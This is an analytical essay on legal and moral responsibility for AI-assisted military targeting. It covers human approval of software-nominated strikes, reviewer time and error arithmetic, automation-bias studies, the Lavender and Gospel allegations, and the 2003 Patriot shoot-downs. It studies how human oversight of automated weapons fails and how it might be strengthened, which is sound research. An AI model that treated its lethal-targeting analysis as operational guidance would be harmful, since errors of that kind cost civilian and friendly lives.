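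Scharf and Bazzy also dispute the precedent for strict liability. Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake argue that taking part in a collective system, such as an AI-assisted military organisation, could be enough to make someone guilty, whatever they intended. They draw on the widest form of "joint criminal enterprise", a doctrine of the Yugoslavia tribunal under which members of a criminal plan are liable for further crimes that were a natural and foreseeable consequence of the plan. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine requires foreseeability, so it is not strict liability. The doctrine also has weak legal standing. Critics call it guilt by association, the Rome Statute does not mention it, and the court that tried the Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia held that it was not part of customary law in 1975.

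Some of this criticism applies to their own proposal. Convicting people who should have known that they were enabling an unsafe system is not far from convicting them for their associates' foreseeable crimes. The proposal may be harsher in one respect, since a joint criminal enterprise at least begins with a shared plan to commit a crime.

Their final objection is that strict liability would require a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute, at a time when governments are reluctant to accept binding limits on their armed forces. Reopening the subject could also give states a chance to weaken the existing Geneva Conventions. Even if governments agreed to it, strict criminal liability would guarantee a defendant for the clinic strike, but the trial would not have to establish whether that person did anything wrong.

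## Systems in which a human approves each action

Armed forces can try to settle responsibility before a strike instead of after it by requiring a human to approve every action. Investigators should then always find somebody who made a decision. The US military describes its practice this way. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). Six months later, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Both statements can be true, because a person can make the final decision with little to base it on.

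### From nomination to order

In the fictional brigade, the software has nominated forty targets, and the approving officer has ninety seconds to review each, or an hour in total. The clinic appears as one row on a screen, showing coordinates, an image with a box around a building, the label "radar", a confidence score, a suggested weapon and perhaps an estimate of civilian harm.

The row doesn't show how old the image is, which sensor readings produced the label, or who set the threshold above which a building counts as a radar site, so the officer doesn't know these things unless the interface displays them elsewhere. The officer can also easily misread the confidence score. In a well-calibrated system, about six in every hundred nominations with a score of 0.94 would be wrong. But the score may measure only how closely the image resembles the radar sites in the training data, in which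 case it has no bearing on whether the building became a clinic last spring.

The officer also can't see what the software left off the list. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a defence-policy publication, distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. A filter can instead remove options before anyone knows they existed. The officer can reject the clinic but can't choose the real radar two streets away if the software never listed it.

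In the ninety seconds allowed, the officer can enlarge the image, look up the coordinates in a register of protected sites, ask an analyst what else supports the label, or ask a legal adviser whether the expected harm is acceptable. Doing all four properly would probably take longer.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes a fictional case of the same pressure in a coalition headquarters. A recommendation to strike arrives at 0247 with a score of 0.94. An ally supplied the model, and an allied intelligence cell that the Australian commander has never met spent sixteen hours on the target. The commander has ninety seconds, including thirty for the legal officer. No standard procedure covers the situation, so the commander improvises, asking the legal officer whose targeting standard applies and putting a question to the allied cell before authorising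 the strike. The strike goes well, which the article attributes to luck. The commander has full authority and asks sensible questions, but can check the ally's work only by asking the ally.

Armed forces can also divide the approval between people. In the Israeli procedure that the NZ Herald describes, an analyst vets the software's recommendation and a senior officer then places the target in a "target bank" for later use. Two people have a chance to catch a mistake, but each may assume that the other has done the checking. A building's use may also change between approval and the strike.

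When an officer clicks to approve an action, the officer exercises delegated authority and legally becomes the person who gave the order. The click does not make an unlawful target lawful or discharge the commander's own duties of supervision. It also does not prove that the officer took the precautions the law requires, because an officer can click without examining the target.

### What makes an approval a decision

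An approval is a real decision only if the officer could have decided differently for a good reason. To do that, the officer needs information from outside the system, time to use it, the competence to understand it, and the power to refuse.

Independent information matters most in the clinic's case. An analyst's note identifying a radar adds nothing if the analyst took the identification from the same software, whereas a recent photograph of ambulances at the door would add a lot. Competence requires knowledge of both the ground and the tool. The officer needs to know the tool's specific faults, for instance that this model confuses rooftop equipment with antennas, as well as the general fact that AI can make mistakes.

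The power to refuse is harder to judge from outside. Every human-in-the-loop system has a reject button, but the consequences of pressing it vary. A superior may demand an explanation for rejections but not for approvals, or rate the cell by the number of targets it approves. A rejected nomination may come back in the next batch. The *War on the Rocks* article argues that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether an institution treats judgement as an obligation or as friction. This seems right, and it means two headquarters could run identical software and produce approvals of very different worth.

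Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo warn in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that these systems can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions, although a human formally remains in charge of each one.

### How many errors get through

Time is the easiest of these conditions to calculate. Suppose that a hypothetical unit has twenty reviewers, each working a ten-hour shift every day. They have 12 minutes for each nomination at 1,000 nominations a day and 2.4 minutes at 5,000. Suppose also that 10 per cent of nominations are wrong and that reviewers catch 60 per cent of the wrong ones. At 5,000 a day, 500 nominations are wrong, the reviewers stop 300, and 200 become orders. Each reviewer handles 250 nominations in a shift and approves ten wrong ones.

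The number of errors that pass is the volume, times the error rate, times the share that reviewers miss. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Nominations a day | Seconds for each | Error rate | Share of errors caught | Wrong nominations approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 720 | 10% | 60% | 40 |
| 5,000 | 144 | 10% | 60% | 200 |
| 5,000 | 144 | 5% | 60% | 100 |
| 5,000 | 144 | 10% | 80% | 100 |
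| 2,500 | 288 | 10% | 60% | 100 |
| 2,500 | 288 | 10% | 80% | 50 |

Halving the volume, halving the error rate or raising the catch rate from 60 to 80 per cent would each halve the number of wrong approvals. But lower volume also gives reviewers longer to look at each action. If the extra time at 2,500 a day raises the catch rate to 80 per cent, as the last row assumes, wrong approvals fall by three quarters. Volume, the input a commander controls most directly, is then also the most important, because it affects both how many errors reach reviewers and what share of them reviewers catch.

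Extra time only helps with errors that a reviewer can find. If no information available to the reviewer shows that the building is a clinic, twelve minutes are no better than two. Also, if reviewers catch the same share of errors at any volume, the proportion of bad orders among those approved stays the same. Forty bad orders in 940 approvals and 200 in 4,700 are both 4.3 per cent. A commander could fairly say that the faster process is no less accurate, but it still hits five times as many wrong places.

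Restoring the longer review at 5,000 nominations a day would take a hundred reviewers instead of twenty. That is possible, but it would give up much of the staff savings that made the software attractive.

### Do people defer to the machine?

The 60 per cent catch rate is the least certain number in the example. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow an automated aid's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook something the aid did not flag. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

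*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the first large experiment with a military theme. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After each judgement, the participant received a recommendation and could change the answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, with or without a record of extensive testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether it was correct.

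Participants with the least AI background switched their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Moderate knowledge of AI seems to make people more deferential than either a little or a lot. But switching wasn't always a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer for themselves, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those with good advice, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. Among only the rounds with wrong advice,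 the predicted rates after adjusting for differences between the groups were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for a less tested one, while civilians barely distinguished between them.

Kahn and colleagues report much more aversion than bias, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. The aversion figure may be too high. The study had 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and four of its nine conditions included AI advice. That implies about 524 rounds with AI advice, close to the published total of 516. The total therefore appears to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, although the paper describes a filter for contradictory advice. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count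 as averse.

The low rate of automation bias is a more secure finding and good news for military training, but the experiments' design favoured it. In both aircraft experiments, participants had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, whereas an approving officer usually sees the label first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the aid is consistently accurate. If that holds for targeting, more accurate software could make reviewers worse at catching its errors. In the example above, if the error rate fell from 10 to 5 per cent but the catch rate fell from 60 to 20 per cent, 200 wrong nominations would still pass.

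In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to the real setting by building a replica of a targeting system and testing it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no automation bias, and Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars have so often repeated the assumption that humans rubber-stamp the software's recommendations that it risks becoming conventional wisdom.

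The complaint is fair, because this is the best evidence available on serving personnel and it contradicts a common prediction. But the study compares trust in human advice with trust in machine advice. An officer who trusts a human analyst too much and a machine slightly less would count as averse to algorithms and might still approve the clinic. Study participants also don't have other cases queued up or a superior waiting for the next one.

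Civilian experiments of 2026 that measured errors are less reassuring:

- *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult items, of which the AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 wrongly. One form of AI help raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. People who saw the model's outputs directly adopted its wrong answers more often than not.
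- *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested AI advice in pathology. The advice improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make automation bias significantly more frequent, but it made people lean on the advice more heavily and worsened the resulting errors.
- *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measured how much evidence people required before saying yes. Those without recommendations kept a steady, cautious standard, while those with recommendations shifted theirs as they went along, even though overall performance stayed the same.

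The military and civilian results are compatible. People seem to resist a machine's answer when they have already formed a view, the stakes feel high and they can check the answer, but to defer when the case is hard and they can see what the machine chose. Either situation could arise in a targeting cell, depending on its design and workload. None of these experiments tests people late in a long shift, after they have reviewed many nominations, when they are probably most likely to stop checking them.

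### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracks and identification signals, and the ship's captain approved the launch. Writers on automation often cite the case, but they disagree about what happened.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, treats the 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of automation bias. In her account, Aegis gave the airliner the icon of an Iranian fighter, and the crew believed the icon despite hard data that contradicted it. Kahn and colleagues give the opposite account, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

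The Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported a descending fighter. This is closer to Kahn and colleagues' version, though the crew's belief that they faced a fighter affected how they read their screens. In either version, the captain had full authority to refuse, and the ship held information that should have led him to do so. But that information did not reach him in a form that contradicted the reports he was hearing. An approving officer therefore needs to receive correct data in a form that shows when it conflicts with other reports.

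The case also shows that human staffs misidentify targets without modern AI. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. She attributes two American strikes there, on a medical facility in 2015 and on a family in 2021, to confirmation bias, the habit of reading ambiguous facts as support for what one already believes. An approving officer who expects the list to contain radars is prone to the same bias.

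### Lavender and Gospel

The most disputed account of how human approval works in practice comes from Gaza, where the Israeli military has used two systems to help find targets. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) profiles fixed targets such as buildings, and Lavender profiles people, according to IEMed (2025), the yearbook of the European Institute of the Mediterranean.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed up to 37,000 people, according to Fortune's (2024) summary. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the list without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or the reasons for a score, according to the passage reprinted by Longreads (2024). One source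 called the human role a "rubber stamp" and spoke of spending about twenty seconds on each target, enough to confirm that the person was male. The officers allegedly knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Another Israeli intelligence officer had earlier told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation.

The Israeli military rejects this account. The IDF calls Gospel and Lavender "merely tools" on its website, saying they help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. It says it is "completely false" that the systems select targets autonomously or that the military uses them to strike unlawfully. A spokesman told critics that Lavender was a database and "not a list of operatives eligible for attack", and that directives require analysts to examine each target independently. UPI (2024) found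 the distinction unclear because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas operative, so a database of suspected operatives would in effect be a list of potential targets.

Outsiders have not established the facts. Fortune could not verify the sources' claims. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The denial describes what directives require but gives no figures for how long reviews took.

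If the allegation is true, what the reviewers checked may be a worse problem than the twenty seconds they spent on it. The alleged check confirmed that the target was male, but the system's typical mistake was to mark men with only a loose connection to a militant group. Spending longer on that check would not reveal such a mistake, because the check could catch almost nobody except a woman listed in error. The speed is still remarkable, since at twenty seconds per name the twenty reviewers in the earlier example could clear 36,000 names in a single shift, nearly the whole reported list.

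Automation bias also may not be the right diagnosis. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests a mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. A commentary from Georgia Tech (2026) argues that lax rules of engagement probably mattered more than automation bias. An officer who skips a check because of misplaced trust has made a personal error, but if the officer was following an army policy that checks were unnecessary, the people who wrote that policy bear more of the responsibility. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction and locate the cause higher up when standard procedures tell personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

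### Blaming the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this problem its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish applies it to a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Two of her cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on operators who were struggling to understand what an automated system was doing.

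The approving officer fits the description closely, and a cynical organisation might even value the approval step because it provides somebody to blame without slowing the system much.

Unlike a crumple zone, however, an officer has choices. The Cove's article closes by reminding its military readers, "You can say no." Armed forces give officers authority over life and death on the understanding that they will use it with care, and train them extensively to do so. An officer who has time to look at the image but leaves it unopened has failed at the job, and the software's involvement excuses this no more than a sergeant's bad advice would. Kahn and colleagues lean this way, describing automation bias as a human error that critics wrongly project onto the technology, unless procedures told operators to follow the technology uncritically.

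Each position fits some cases, and the conditions for a genuine decision help to show which. An officer who had twelve minutes, a current photograph one click away and a recent warning about mislabelled clinics deserves blame for approving the strike. It would be unjust to blame equally an officer who had 250 nominations to work through with only the software's label to go on, and who knew that the last officer to slow the queue had lost the post. That officer could still have objected, and perhaps should have, but whoever arranged the work is more at fault.

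Disciplining the officer also need not reduce the commander's responsibility, since responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. The practical danger is that an inquiry will stop once it has identified the officer. Blame short of a conviction matters here because neither of them may be criminally liable. Crootof thinks criminal law should not punish wartime acts that nobody committed wilfully, which would leave most careless approvals to other forms of accountability.

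### Slower, doubled, tested or fewer

A forced delay is the simplest remedy. The interface could disable the approve button for the first two minutes, or until the officer had opened the image. A timer alone is easy to defeat, because the officer can wait for it to expire without studying the image. Requiring the officer to make a judgement first works better. The officer sees the image without the label, records what the building appears to be, and then sees the software's label. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which asking people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. The West Point task, which produced a low rate of deference, used the same order.

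Explanations are a less reliable aid. They reduced the Israeli participants' aversion to the software, but an officer who trusts the software more will not necessarily catch more of its mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people accept recommendations more often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that may account for the difference. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An officer who can zoom in on the roof can check the explanation "Radar, because of the rooftop antenna", but without the image the explanation only makes the label more persuasive.

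If a second reviewer independently catches 60 per cent of the 200 errors that passed the first review, only 80 remain. But if the same twenty people do both reviews, the time for each review falls from 144 seconds to 72. The reviews are also hard to keep independent when both reviewers see the same label, or when the second knows that the first approved. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes NASA flight-deck experiments in which some crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists, and they also talked less with one another before deciding.

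The Cove's article proposes a second authority only above a threshold, such as a high estimate of civilian harm or a recommendation from an ally's system. This would take less time than a second review of every nomination. If one nomination in ten needed a second review, the average time available for each review would fall only from 144 to about 131 seconds. But the software may supply the estimate that triggers the rule. If it mislabels a clinic as a radar, it may also give a low estimate of civilian harm, and the rule might not trigger. The article also suggests five questions for the legal officer, starting with a good one, whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. In the article's scenario, however, the officer would have only six seconds per question.

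Planting test errors would let a commander measure what share of errors reviewers catch, instead of guessing. Airport security services already project images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice. A targeting cell could mix 100 known false nominations into the day's 5,000, about five for each reviewer, which would leave roughly three seconds less for each review. If reviewers caught 60, the commander would know that the true catch rate for errors of that kind was probably between 50 and 70 per cent. The cell should also count how many correct nominations reviewers rejected, since somebody who rejects everything would catch every test error.

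Seeding false target nominations to test reviewers is itself dangerous, because one that a reviewer approves could reach a weapon, which must never happen. Seeding also measures only the mistakes that its designers thought of. But a commander who has read that reviewers miss 40 per cent of false targets, and leaves the pace of review unchanged, can no longer claim not to have known the risk.

With a fixed staff, a serious minimum review time limits how many nominations can be reviewed. If 5,000 nominations arrive each day, twenty reviewers who must spend 12 minutes on each can handle 1,000, and the other 4,000 wait. Commanders will object that some of those 4,000 are launchers about to fire, and in an intense war this is a strong objection. The limit therefore needs a rule for which nominations to review first, and an exception for immediate threats that is narrow enough to keep the limit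 effective.

Shereshevsky gives another reason for limits, one that would hold even if reviewers made no mistakes. In his illustration, a human-led process might find a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce fifty a day. The law does not require attacks on lawful targets, and the scarcity of targets used to impose some restraint. He and Yuval Shany suggest tightening the proportionality rule for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. One version would presume a strike unlawful when expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, and another would allow such harm only for high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high value" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by hiding among civilians even more. Applying either limit before review would also leave fewer strikes for humans to review.

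Scharf and Bazzy caution that insisting on human oversight where it doesn't work can distract from technical safeguards or bans on some uses. For a cell that receives 5,000 nominations a day, a filter that blocks every known medical site before human review may well save more lives than reviewing each nomination for longer. But the filter catches only the clinics in its database, so protecting the rest depends on the reviewers and on the commander who sets how many nominations they must clear per shift.

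## Systems in which a human supervises and can stop the machine

A crew under missile attack does not have time to review every target, so armed forces let some systems act unless a supervising human stops them. Under this human-on-the-loop design, every strike goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing, whereas a system that requires an officer's approval would carry out none.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) accepts that air defence needs systems that a human supervises and can stop. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Army's Patriot missile system over more than 35 years. He argues that people who have to approve each shot can't keep up when many missiles arrive at once. He is much less confident that people can supervise a system that fires without waiting for their approval.

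### Limits set before activation

Suppose the fictional brigade stops reviewing lists and instead releases a group of armed drones that search for air-defence units and attack what they find. Before launch, the commander sets an area of 10 by 10 kilometres, a duration of one hour, a target type (radars and launchers) and a maximum of six engagements.

These limits don't give equal protection. The limit on target type depends on the software identifying targets correctly. If it mistakes the clinic for a radar site, the clinic counts as a permitted target. The limit on area still works when the software mislabels a building, as long as the drones navigate correctly. If the sector has one building per 50 square kilometres that the software would mistake for a target, the box contains two on average. Halving the length of each side would reduce that average to 0.5. The limit on duration matters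 most for things that move or change, such as a convoy of ambulances. The cap on engagements is the crudest limit but the most dependable, because six attacks can hit at most six wrong places, however bad the software is.

During the hour, the supervisor watches each drone's position, the object it has selected and that object's label, the time left before the attack, the number of engagements remaining and the state of the radio link. The supervisor can reject one target, hold fire everywhere or end the mission. The drone has to receive the command over the radio link while the weapon can still turn away. A Patriot operator can halt an engagement before launch or abort the missile in flight.

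If a drone hits the clinic, nobody will have ordered that strike, but the commander will have ordered the activation. An investigator would therefore ask why the box included a clinic, what the commander knew about the error rate and why the mission needed a full hour. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler describes responsibility as moving "upstream", into rules of engagement, operational constraints and the authorisation itself. He compares the commander to a ship's captain who is asleep when negligence causes a collision. The Navy still relieves her of command, because a captain has to build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision.

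Supervisors remain accountable for not sending a stop command, but only if they had a real chance to send it.

### The intervention window

A radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, closing at 600 metres per second. It will arrive in about 33 seconds. If the system needs 15 seconds to process and display the track, the supervisor has about 18 seconds left. If three missiles arrive together, that leaves about 6 seconds for each.

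| Detected at | Closing speed | Time to impact | Processing | Time left | For each of three tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 600 m/s | 33 s | 15 s | 18 s | 6 s |
| 60 km | 600 m/s | 100 s | 15 s | 85 s | 28 s |
| 20 km | 1,200 m/s | 17 s | 15 s | 2 s | under 1 s |
| 20 km | 600 m/s | 33 s | 5 s | 28 s | 9 s |

Doubling the missile's speed halves the time to impact but cuts the supervisor's time to intervene by more than 90 per cent, because processing takes as long as before. Faster software can therefore help the supervisor, provided the commander doesn't use the time saved to fire sooner.

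The supervisor has less than 18 seconds to act, because that figure runs until impact and the interceptor must launch earlier. If the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and must meet the missile at least 5 kilometres away, it needs 5 seconds to reach that distance. The missile gets there 25 seconds after detection, so the interceptor must launch by the twentieth second. That leaves the supervisor 5 seconds to prevent the launch, or less than 2 seconds for each of three tracks. Being able to abort the interceptor in flight would add up to 5 seconds.

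A supervisor who has six seconds to stop a system can press the button in time but can rarely find a reason to press it. A real veto depends on the same things as a real approval, including information from outside the system, such as the fact that a friendly aircraft is due back on this route. The supervisor must also understand what the system will do next and be able to get a stop command to it in time. If the screen shows only the system's own label, the veto is nominal even when the supervisor has minutes to decide.

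When a supervisor has no time to check a track, the system's default determines whether it fires. A supervisor who needs 15 seconds to check each track can check only one of three in an 18-second window. A supervised system fires at the other two, while a system that needs approval for each target does not. Firing is better if the tracks are missiles with chemical warheads, but worse if they are friendly aircraft.

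Long quiet periods make the problem worse. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

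### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

General Vane asked because Patriot batteries had shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. According to Hawley, its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where identification is much harder, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

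Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's descent matched the software's profile for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The profile was very broad because it covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

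The crew had about a minute to decide, far longer than in the example above. The extra time didn't save the Tornado, because they had little information that contradicted the system's label. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The British board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. It also found that if they had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

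Commanders responded by keeping Patriot units in automatic mode but putting their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at a battalion command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

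The new check had turned a routine instruction into the approval to fire, and the director either did not know this or forgot it. A press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database gives a different version, based on the official summary, in which the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts disagree about whether a human decided to fire, which is the most important fact for accountability. Any command that releases a weapon should therefore be clearly labelled as a command to fire, so that neither the person who gives it nor a later investigator can mistake it for preparation.

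The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot's two fatal errors amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they were also two of only eleven engagements, the 18 per cent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called an unacceptable rate of fratricide. A commander who activates a system needs to know both figures, since a very low error rate can still produce a high share of wrong shots when real targets are rare. The panel recommended more operator involvement and control.

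After the second shoot-down, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, went further and prohibited them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain permission, but luckily no more missiles came.

The Navy's Aegis ships are not a clear example of manual control being safer. In 1988 the captain of the *Vincennes* personally approved the launch that destroyed an airliner. In December 2024 an American cruiser shot down a Navy F/A-18. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* covers that case.

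### Who answered for the shoot-downs

The British board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, which was shot down by a Patriot crew. The defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, which he called typical of aircraft accidents (Caplin, 2004). American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence by the crew and that nobody faced charges or discipline.

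In the F/A-18 case, Hawley reports that an Army board recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general officer for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman later said that no disciplinary action was warranted, and it is unclear what became of the recommendation.

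It may well have been right to spare the crews. But several factors on the British list were decisions people had made well before the Tornado appeared. They had chosen the broad missile profile, written the firing doctrine, and sent a battery to war ahead of its communications equipment. As Filler describes, decisions had moved to an earlier stage, but accountability had not moved with them, and the published summaries name none of the people who made these decisions.

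The Army could not claim that the problem was unforeseen. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about automation in air defence, and a technical specialist on the investigating team later told him that it "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in Iraq. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let operators' wider awareness of the airspace atrophy. Ten years after the shoot-downs, the Pentagon's operational-testing office, DOT&E, still found Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, which would mean that whoever cut the training also removed the human from the loop.

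### Control as the means to responsible command

The contested standard of meaningful human control requires humans to have enough understanding, time and power to direct a use of force. Such phrases can easily become empty. Hawley recalls that American air defence worked for about twenty years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. Officials would declare that a system met the requirement even if it had little more than "a warm body" at the console.

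Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, tries to give the standard a definite meaning. Miller, a US Army lawyer, defines meaningful human control as the control that responsible command requires. To meet their legal duties, commanders must be able to do three things with an autonomous weapon:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces
- limit at least when and where it operates
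- investigate why it did something unexpected.

Miller considers a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes other objects for tanks slightly more often than a person would. On a road far from any town, a commander could use it within a limited area and time, choose hours with little civilian traffic and put up roadblocks. Closer to a town, she might also need to program no-fire areas around hospitals and religious buildings. If the weapon cannot tell tanks from civilian vehicles in the streets, she needs a person to supervise it or a weapon that waits for approval.

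This scheme is practical and gives an investigator specific questions to ask, but it is somewhat circular. The commander must have whatever control is necessary and reasonable to prevent violations, but people dispute what "necessary and reasonable" means. Two commanders could read the same test results, set very different limits and both claim to comply.

Like Jenks, Miller would excuse an error that nobody could foresee, but not its repetition, and he concludes that an accident can be unforeseeable only once. The Patriot cases cast doubt on this. In the first, the software misread a real aircraft. In the second, interference produced a false track, and a safeguard added after the first accident helped cause the launch. The accidents happened within two weeks of each other, yet each was arguably the first of its kind. If investigators describe each accident narrowly, a commander could claim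 several "first" accidents. Miller's rule therefore works only if they define the danger broadly, for instance as "this system fires at friendly aircraft".

### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders decide in advance what an autonomous system may do while no human can direct it, and record this in an advance control directive. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide.

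A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, using simulations. In these, the team would slow down a system that reacts in milliseconds until people could follow each choice, and speed up an undersea vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks. The directive would describe the machine's capabilities, the conditions it suits, its authorised missions and limits, the applicable law, the commander's goals and how much risk the commander will accept. It would also state which behaviours the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does, along with safety procedures, plans for recovering the machine if it is damaged, and the records the machine must keep.

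The division of responsibility between manufacturer and commander is the most useful of these, because the Patriot inquiries had no document recording it. A signed directive would have shown who accepted the missile profile and on what advice. Devitt also borrows a condition from medicine. Just as a patient's consent is defective if the doctors withheld important facts, a commander who received only partial information can't be fully responsible for signing. Responsibility would then fall on whoever withheld the information.

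But the main objection also comes from medicine. Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and nobody can discuss every combination of illness and treatment beforehand. War is no easier to predict. A directive covering only ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether civilians are present or an ally is nearby, has 1,024 possible combinations, and a team that spent ten minutes on each would need about 170 hours.

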